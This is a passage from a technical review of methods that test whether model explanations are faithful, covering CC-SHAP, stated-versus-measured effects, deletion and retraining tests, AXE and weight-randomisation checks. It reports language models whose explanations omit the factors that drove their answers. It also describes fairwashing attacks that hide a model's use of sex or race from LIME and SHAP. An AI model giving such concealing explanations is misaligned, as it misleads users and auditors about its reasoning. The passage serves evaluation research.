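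Attribution patching only estimates the effects of changing a model, so the researchers checked the result by intervening directly. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many matrices as faithful ones to recover the same share. This is good evidence that deciding and reporting rely on more of the same components in the faithful models. Even randomly chosen matrices recovered more in those models, so the overlap seems to be spread widely through the adapter.

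Some faithful models still had low cosine similarities. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these may be "correct confabulators", whose reports are accurate but come from a process unconnected with their decisions.

### The words behind an answer and its explanation

Most explanations from language models are prose. Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a way to score these, CC-SHAP, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023). It compares the input tokens (words or fragments of words) that contributed to an answer with those that contributed to its explanation.

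1. Estimate each input token's Shapley value for the answer, and divide these values by the sum of their absolute values.
2. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

Suppose the input has three tokens, whose scaled contributions to the answer are (0.6, 0.3, -0.1). The explanation has two tokens, and the input tokens' contributions to them are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.75, 0.25), which average to (0.25, 0.625, 0.125). The CC-SHAP score is the cosine similarity between this average and the contributions to the answer, which is 0.70.

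Real scores were much lower. Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models on five tasks, with 100 examples per task. Average scores for explanations written after the answer ranged from -0.27 to 0.26. Chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral usually scored higher than the base versions, and model size had no clear effect. When models reasoned before answering, the highest score, 0.35, came from GPT-2 on a common-sense task where it did no better than guessing.

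The scores also depend on the attribution method. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) replaced SHAP with two faster methods, LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients, and collected 428,000 explanations from two Llama models. The average cosine similarities ranged from 0.02 to 0.16 and the Spearman correlations from 0.11 to 0.46.

Admoni and colleagues prefer Spearman correlation, partly because it separates good and bad explanations more clearly. In one setting with five explanations per question, the Spearman correlation averaged 0.05 for the worst explanation and 0.32 for the best, while the cosine similarity went only from 0.077 to 0.087. But the best and worst of five random rankings of 75 words would differ by about as much as the Spearman scores did, so the wider spread may be noise.

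Admoni and colleagues also compared how LIME and Integrated Gradients ranked the five explanations. The two methods chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Random rankings of five items would give the same figures on average, though Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement. When they trained models to write explanations with higher scores, the gains mostly did not carry over from one attribution method to another.

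### Is self-consistency necessary for faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP and earlier tests measure self-consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They are right that it isn't sufficient. Suppose the word "woman" leads a model both to reject a job applicant and to write that she lacks experience. The answer and the explanation depend on the same word, so the CC-SHAP score could be 1 even though the explanation leaves out the real reason.

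They also argue that in a faithful explanation, the input tokens must contribute similarly to the answer and to the explanation, but this is not true in general. Suppose a model refuses a loan, and the applicant's bankruptcy contributes 0.7 to the refusal while a high income contributes -0.3. A full explanation would cite the bankruptcy and add that it outweighed the income. If the two facts contribute 0.6 and 0.4 to that explanation, the cosine similarity is 0.55. An explanation that leaves out the income, with contributions of 1 and 0, scores 0.92. The full explanation scores lower because the income contributed negatively to the refusal but positively to the explanation.

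The experiments with random preferences provide another counterexample. Macbeth's choice has to depend on the measurements of the two condos, but a correct report of his weights should not, because the weights are the same for every pair. A perfectly faithful model would therefore use different parts of the input to make the choice and to report the weights.

An explanation must still be consistent with the model's behaviour in a weaker sense. If the bankruptcy is cited as a reason, it must have affected the answer. But that requirement applies to the explanation's content, whereas CC-SHAP measures which parts of the input the model used to write it.

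The same problem makes results for images hard to interpret. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) found that four models relied more on the image when explaining than when answering, which they regard as an inconsistency. The models may have answered from the text alone and then used the image to justify their answers. But describing a picture in a sentence may just require more visual information than choosing between two captions.

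Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested CC-SHAP on explanations whose faithfulness they could control. They gave one copy of a model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher and another the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both should deny that she is a singer, but for different reasons, so an explanation that mentions research is faithful only for the copy that was given the researcher fact. On such questions, CC-SHAP scored the faithful explanation higher 55% of the time for one model and 54% for another, where chance is 50%.

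Across four tasks and two models, the figures for explanations written after the answer ranged from 35% to 90%. Both extremes came from a task in which the models often didn't adopt the false facts, so the 54% and 55% are more informative. They suggest that a low CC-SHAP score is a poor reason to reject an explanation. They don't disprove that a high score is necessary for faithfulness, since faithful and unfaithful explanations could both have scored high.

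### Stated and measured effects

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compared what models mention in their explanations with what changes their answers. For each fact in a question, they had GPT-4o rewrite the question with that fact removed or altered. The measured effect is how much the tested model's distribution of answers shifts. The stated effect is how often its explanations imply that the fact mattered. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two, estimated with a statistical model that pools information across questions.

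| Model | Social bias questions (90% interval) | Medical questions (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Matton and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 gave the most faithful explanations. But with 30 questions per dataset, the intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the models is uncertain.

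One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks which man is generally incompetent. All three models almost always replied that they couldn't tell.

| Fact | GPT-3.5: measured | GPT-3.5: stated | GPT-4o: measured | GPT-4o: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
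| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The men's wealth affected GPT-4o's answer most, but its explanations never mentioned it. They cited the men's tasks, which hardly affected the answer. GPT-4o's score was -0.34. When Matton and colleagues removed the men's wealth from the question, both GPT models often chose the man who was asking for help. The researchers infer that safety training had made the models cautious about questions that mention social identity, and that the explanations did not reveal this.

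GPT-3.5 had a high score of 0.72 on the same question because its explanations correctly cited the men's tasks, although they also hid the influence of wealth. A user worried about bias would learn more from the row for wealth than from the correlation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's measured effects were all 0.03, which left almost no variation for its explanations to match, so its score of 0.45 (interval -0.18 to 1.00) means very little for this question.

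The measured effects also have no sign, so an explanation that cited wealth but got the direction of its influence wrong would score as high as a correct one.

### Where do a model's numbers come from?

Models can also produce importance scores from a general rule, without using any information about their own decisions. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked models to decide whether two records described the same item and to score each attribute's importance. When asked about its method, one model reported that it gave positive scores to attributes that differed and negative scores to those that matched, and based the sizes on general knowledge of which attributes matter. This self-report could be wrong, but anyone could apply such a rule without access to the model, so agreement with a reference would not show self-knowledge.

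One way to check a model's account of itself is to test whether other models can explain it equally well. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to describe what activates features inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the reference descriptions, while Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another family, scored 70. Li and colleagues see this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings. But two closely related models, Llama-3-8B and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, both scored 77, so the advantage may come from similar internal representations rather than from being the same model.

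The reference descriptions in that study came from an automated interpretability method, so they are proxies. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly trains models to name the word that an attribution method ranks as most influential. If the method picks the wrong word, the model learns to name that word too.

Scores for self-explanations also have to penalise omissions. *NeuroFaith* (2025) measures the share of concepts in an explanation that matter inside the model, so an explanation that names one important concept and leaves out nine others gets a perfect score. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) counts both omissions and false claims of reliance. It gives a model a question with an extra piece of information, checks whether that information influenced the answer, and asks the model whether it relied on the information.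 Models that always say yes, always say no or answer at random score 0.50.

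## How can faithfulness be tested without a reference explanation?

Without a trusted reference, evaluators can compare an attribution with the model's behaviour. For example, removing a high-scoring word should change the prediction. Evaluators can also retrain the model without the highest-scoring features, try to predict its output from those features alone, or randomise its weights and check whether the explanation changes.

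### Removing the highest-scoring features

The deletion test removes features one at a time, highest score first, and records the model's output after each step. Removing a feature means replacing it with a baseline value, such as a black pixel. If the attribution is good, the output should drop early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from a baseline input, often a blurred copy of the image, and restores the features in the same order, with a larger area being better.

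Suppose a classifier's probability that a review is positive depends on three words as follows.

| Words present | Probability |
|---|---|
| superb, moving, long | 0.9 |
| superb, moving | 0.8 |
| superb | 0.6 |
| moving, long | 0.4 |
| long | 0.2 |
| none | 0.1 |

An explanation that ranks the words "superb", "moving" and "long" in that order gives the deletion curve 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, with an area of 0.37. The reverse ranking gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1, with an area of 0.63. Insertion swaps the two areas.

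Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which the ERASER benchmark uses for text, apply the same idea to a selected set of words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when those words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Selecting "superb" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.5 and a sufficiency of 0.3, while selecting "long" gives 0.1 and 0.7.

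The prediction-gap measures in OpenXAI add noise to features instead of removing them. PGI adds a little Gaussian noise to the k most important features, holds the others fixed, and averages the absolute change in the predicted probability. PGU adds the noise to the other features, so a low value is better. Agarwal and colleagues average both measures over all values of k.

Removing a feature and adding noise to it test different things. At the input (-1, 3), the small model f(x) = 2·x1 + x2 outputs 1. Setting x2 to zero lowers the output by 3, while setting x1 to zero raises it by 2, so x2 has the larger effect. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the output by an average of 0.16 when added to x1 and 0.08 when added to x2. So methods that return contributions score better on deletion tests, while methods that return sensitivities score better on PGI, which adds noise. Choosing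 between these tests means choosing a definition of importance, as choosing a reference does.

These tests also use only the order of the scores. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the attributions (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1.1, 100). Both produce the same deletion curve, although the second makes one feature look far more important than the others.

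Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, add a penalty to fix this. At each step they compare the model's output with the share of the total attribution used so far, and they subtract the average gap from the insertion score. For a picture of a warplane, a variant of Integrated Gradients had an insertion score of 0.992 and a penalty of 0.183, leaving 0.809. Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back through the network, had an insertion score of 0.975 and a penalty of 0.067, leaving 0.908. The penalty therefore reverses their order, which Walker and colleagues consider correct because guided backpropagation's map is sharper. But sharpness is a matter of plausibility, and guided backpropagation does badly when researchers scramble the model's weights, as described below.

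The main weakness of perturbation tests is that the altered inputs can be unlike anything in the training data. For example, blacking out part of a photograph may make a classifier less confident regardless of what that part showed. LIME and KernelSHAP share this weakness.

One reply is to train models on inputs with missing features. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model that their company, Guide Labs, trained to fill in masked words. For this model, a mask is a familiar sign that a position contains no information. This approach helps only with models trained this way. Even for them, a mask that hides exactly the most informative words may be unusual, because the training masks were random.

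### Removing features and retraining

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed another solution, ROAR (remove and retrain).

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the pixels with the highest scores, say the top 90%, with a fixed value.
3. Train a new model on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Compare the result with the accuracy after removing random pixels. A good attribution should cause a larger drop.

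ROAR retrains the model on images with missing pixels, so a drop in accuracy can no longer be explained by the model never having seen such images. But the attribution explains the original model, not the retrained one. Suppose two features are identical, each reveals the label, and the original model uses only the first. The correct attribution is (1, 0). After ROAR removes the first feature, the retrained model learns to use the second and is just as accurate, so ROAR gives the correct attribution a poor score.

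Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods did no better than random scores. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) got a similar result on three image datasets, where gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random scores.

They attribute this largely to the signs of the scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with large negative scores remain, and these often contain a lot of information about the label. A feature can get a negative score for a class even when it supports that class. Suppose an image classifier gives "kite" and "parachute" a probability of 0.50 each, and a feature then adds 1 to the raw score for "kite" and 3 to the raw score for "parachute". The probability of "kite" falls to 0.12, so the feature's contribution to that probability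 is negative. If ROAR leaves the feature in, the new model can use it to recognise kites.

Cai and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the highest-scoring features instead of removing them, and measuring how much accuracy remains. They also propose a version that retrains only the last layer, which stays closer to the original model and is about 100 times faster than full retraining. In the example with two identical features, if the earlier layers ignore the second one, keeping only that feature gives the last layer no information and accuracy falls to chance. Keeping only the first feature preserves accuracy, so the correct attribution scores higher on this test.

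The table shows accuracy when the top features are kept minus accuracy when the features with the largest absolute scores are removed, combined over a range of proportions. Higher values are better.

| Dataset and model | Gradient saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | -1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| STL-10, EfficientNet | -0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
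| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet, Swin transformer | -5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Cai and colleagues see the first three rows as support for their test, because they expected this order from theory. However, the test replaces removed pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which gives that method an advantage.

One explanation the paper offers for the poor result on the Swin transformer is that effects cancel out. In its example, f(x) = (x1 - x2)² with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both features zero, although removing either one changes the output from 0 to 1. The paper suggests averaging over many paths from the baseline to the input, but this wouldn't help in the example. The output is 0 at both ends, so the contributions sum to zero along every path, and an average that treats the two features alike must give each of them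 zero.

Retraining also introduces a problem, because the pattern of removed pixels can reveal the label. Li and colleagues blanked out 70% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image in two ways. The first removed only the centre, and the second removed the centre and a small region at the edge whose position depended on the class. Both destroyed most of the useful content, and the original model's accuracy was below 0.3 on either set. Retrained models reached about 0.6 on the first set but 0.88 on the second, because the blank region at the edge revealed the class. One remedy, ROAD, makes the removed regions harder to detect by filling them with noisy averages of nearby pixels.

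ROAR can also fail to distinguish good attributions from bad ones when many features contain the same information. In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested ROAR on two classes that differed in all 64 features. Adding noise to a correct attribution did not change the results of ROAR or ROAD, probably because a few remaining features were enough to tell the classes apart. Their method, GOAR, did detect the noise. It subtracts the attribution from the whole input, uses a generative model to make the result realistic again, and then retrains.

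### Predicting the model's output from real data

Rawal and colleagues' AXE measures how well an explanation's top features predict the model's output, without artificial inputs or retraining. They designed it to satisfy three principles. Two of them, local contextualization and model relativism, underlie the objections to fixed references in earlier sections. The third, on-manifold evaluation, is an objection to perturbation tests because it requires that an evaluation not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

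AXE works as follows.

1. For each record, take the n features with the largest absolute scores.
2. Using only those features, find the k most similar records in the dataset.
3. Predict the model's output for the record from its outputs for those neighbours.
4. Report how often this prediction is right.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters of data, centred at (2, 2), (-2, 2), (-2, -2) and (2, -2), and a model that outputs 1 when x1 is positive and 0 otherwise. Take the record (2, 2), with n = 1. If the explanation ranks x1 first, the record's neighbours all have x1 near 2, so the model outputs 1 for all of them and AXE predicts correctly. If it ranks x2 first, the neighbours come from both upper clusters and the model outputs 1 for about half of them, so AXE's prediction is no better than a guess.

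In this example, PGI depends heavily on the amount of noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 almost never makes x1 negative, so PGI is practically zero for both explanations. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 to x1 changes the output 16% of the time, but many of the noisy points fall in the empty space between clusters.

Rawal and colleagues also applied AXE to the diabetes prediction from the first section, for which four methods gave conflicting explanations. With four features and five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. They conclude that SHAP's explanation is the most useful. However, these scores appear to be the share of the five neighbours with the same prediction, in which case SHAP and Integrated Gradients differ by only one patient.

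AXE's main weakness is that a feature can predict the model's output without the model using it. Suppose a lending model uses only the applicant's sex, and another feature, occupation type, matches sex for 97.5% of applicants. An explanation that names occupation type would get an AXE score of about 0.975, while the correct explanation would get 1. If the two features always matched, both explanations would get the same score.

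Interactions cause the opposite error. If the model's output is the product of two features, as the label was in an earlier example, AXE with n = 1 would give both features a low score.

An explainer can also get a high AXE score without describing the model at all. Suppose ten features are unrelated to the model's output, and a prediction from any one of them is right half the time. An explainer designed to exploit this could choose, for each record, a feature whose neighbours happen to give the right answer. If the features are independent, it would find one for 99.9% of records.

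Rawal and colleagues would not count all of this as error, because they define a good explanation as one that names the features most predictive of the model's output. They cite user studies in which explanations were useful when they helped people predict what a model would do. Occupation may be nearly as good an answer as sex for that purpose, but it is the wrong answer for an auditor who wants to know what the model uses.

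### Detecting explanations that mislead

Slack and colleagues (2020) showed how to attack LIME and SHAP with the fairwashing method described earlier. The model uses a protected feature, such as sex or race, only on real inputs, so the explanations attribute the model's predictions to a harmless decoy feature.

Rawal and colleagues used ten such models to check whether AXE, PGI and PGU could identify the false explanations. They wrote the explanations by hand, and each named one feature as the most important. A measure passed if it scored the explanation naming the protected feature above those naming a decoy. AXE passed on all ten models, PGI on seven and PGU on three. The table shows the scores for four of the models.

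| Dataset and method fooled | PGI: protected | PGI: decoy | PGI: other features | AXE: protected | AXE: decoy | AXE: other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, LIME | 0.032 | 0.148 | 0.018 | 1.000 | 0.680 | 0.617 |
| COMPAS, LIME | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.067 | 0.992 | 0.739 | 0.534 |
| COMPAS, SHAP | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.009 | 0.968 | 0.761 | 0.527 |
| Communities and Crime, LIME | 0.103 | 0.000 | 0.029 | 1.000 | 0.765 | 0.793 |

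PGI did even worse than its seven passes indicate. The second row counts as a pass, although explanations naming other features got a PGI score eleven times that of the correct one. If a pass also required the explanation naming the protected feature to score higher than those naming other features, PGI would pass only four times, while AXE would still pass ten times.

The results show the danger of relying on artificial inputs, but this was an easy case for AXE. The models used a single feature on real data, so that feature predicted their outputs almost perfectly. An attacker who expected AXE could choose a decoy closely correlated with the protected feature, and the gap between the two would nearly disappear.

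### Scrambling the model's weights

In a parameter randomisation test, high similarity counts against an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues explained a trained network's prediction, replaced the network's weights with random ones, explained the prediction again and compared the two explanations. If they are nearly the same, the explanation can't depend on what the network learned.

In the main version, they randomised the layers one after another, starting from the output, which took 17 steps for the image classifier Inception v3. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them, then compared those networks' maps with those of normally trained networks.

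Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the network was randomized. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison used absolute values.

Passing is only a minimum requirement. A method that used the weights to seed a random number generator would pass easily and explain nothing.

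A correct method can also do badly on this test. Suppose scrambling changes the small model's weights from (2, 1) to (-1, 3). The cosine similarity between the two gradients is 0.14. At the input (-1, 3), the contributions change from (-2, 3) to (1, 9), and their similarity is 0.77, because both are the weights multiplied by the same input. Both sets of contributions are correct, but a reader might take 0.77 as a sign that the method ignores the weights.

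#### Why some methods ignore the later layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) explain why several methods fail. Methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation start with a score at the output and pass it back to the input layer by layer, using their own rules instead of the gradient. Some of these rules keep only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector.

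For example, let (1, 0) stand for "explain the cat" and (0, 1) for "explain the dog", and let each layer multiply by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2).

| Layers passed | Cat | Dog | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

After three layers the two explanations are almost the same. Negative matrix entries can prevent this. If the matrix had rows (2, -1) and (1, 2), the vectors would stay at right angles through any number of layers.

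Sixt and colleagues turned this into a measure called cosine similarity convergence. They replace the real scores at a chosen layer with random vectors, pass them back, and compute the cosine similarity of the results at each earlier layer. A value near 1 means the method has lost the information from the layers above. On two large image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, every method of this type converged except DeepLIFT, in which positive and negative scores can influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that influence, DeepLIFT converged too. On VGG-16, one form of layer-wise relevance propagation gave practically the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

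#### How far the verdict depends on the set-up

Binder, Hedström and their colleagues have criticised randomisation tests because the result depends on the similarity measure and on how the evaluator normalises the maps. Suppose randomising the model's weights shrinks an attribution from (4, 2, 1) to (0.04, 0.02, 0.01). The two maps are far apart in Euclidean distance, so the method passes, but if the evaluator first divides each map by its largest value, they become identical and the method fails. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled their maps and acknowledge that this can hide properties such as completeness.

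Other studies support this. In a test of an image transformer, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that the original and randomised maps were more similar by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) warns that results can depend on how one randomises the weights.

The choice of images also matters. If a picture contains only one object, a random network's saliency map may highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed these tests.

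A method can also fail the randomisation test yet still do well when evaluators remove features. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) mentions earlier research that found this for many methods with modified backpropagation rules. The two results are compatible. A map that outlines the main object will usually mark pixels that the classifier needs, so deleting them lowers the prediction. But if the map is the same for "cat" and "dog", it doesn't explain why the model chose one over the other.

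### Do agreement scores and these tests rank methods alike?

Sometimes they rank them almost identically. Agarwal and colleagues report both agreement with the model's weights and PGI for the same logistic regressions.

| Method | HELOC: rank correlation with weights | HELOC: PGI | Adult income: rank correlation with weights | Adult income: PGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 | 1.000 | 0.124 |
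| LIME | 0.946 | 0.076 | 0.876 | 0.126 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.045 | 0.319 | 0.062 |
| Gradient times input | 0.291 | 0.046 | 0.215 | 0.062 |
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.039 | 0.003 | 0.043 |

Across the seven methods, PGI and the agreement score have a Pearson correlation of 0.99 on each dataset. Both measure sensitivity, so this correlation doesn't independently confirm the agreement scores. In a logistic regression, equal noise on every feature changes the prediction most through the features with the largest weights, so ranking features by weight is the best way to get a high PGI. SHAP scores low on both measures because it reports contributions, so its low PGI is no more evidence of an error than its low agreement score.

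Tests based on retraining give conflicting answers. Park and colleagues correlated the accuracy drops in ROAR and GOAR with OpenXAI's agreement scores. The results for the rank-correlation score were as follows:

| Dataset | ROAR | GOAR |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income | -0.84 | 0.93 |
| HELOC | -0.80 | 0.82 |
| Artificial data | -0.92 | 0.53 |

Methods that agreed with the weights therefore tended to do badly in ROAR and well in GOAR. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that GOAR is accurate and ROAR is not. However, GOAR moves each input in the direction opposite to its attribution. In a linear model, this lowers the output by an amount proportional to the cosine similarity between the attribution and the weights. So GOAR is likely to match the agreement scores even if the user wants to know something other than sensitivity.

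The two attempts to improve on ROAR also rank methods differently. In GOAR, gradient saliency and SmoothGrad consistently came first on real datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, Integrated Gradients beat both on those two datasets. The likely reason is that GOAR treats an attribution as a direction in which to move the input, which suits attributions that measure sensitivity, while Cai and colleagues replace features with a baseline, which suits attributions that measure contribution.

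Results can differ even for the same measure. Rawal and colleagues report that random scores ranked particularly well on PGI and PGU in their OpenXAI experiments, but in the table above random scores have the lowest PGI on both datasets.

A test can also support a false explanation if it makes the same assumption as the method that produced the explanation. For the German credit model built to fool LIME, LIME's artificial inputs hide the discrimination, so its explanation names the decoy feature. PGI also uses artificial inputs, and it scored the decoy at 0.148 and the protected feature at 0.032. An auditor who used PGI to check LIME would conclude that the false explanation was right. AXE would have exposed the error because it uses only real records. It scored the protected feature at 1.000 and the decoy at 0.680.
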